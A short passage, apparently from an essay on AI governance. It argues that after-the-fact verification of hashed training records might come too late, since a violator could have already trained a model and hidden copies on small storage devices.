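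If governments wait for proof, they may still be able to establish later what happened, because the hashes would still exist and the verifier could challenge old records after the flood, just as seismologists can return to old recordings. But by then the violator might have finished training its model and copied it to small storage devices. Inspectors might find the data centre where the model was trained but have much more trouble finding every copy.
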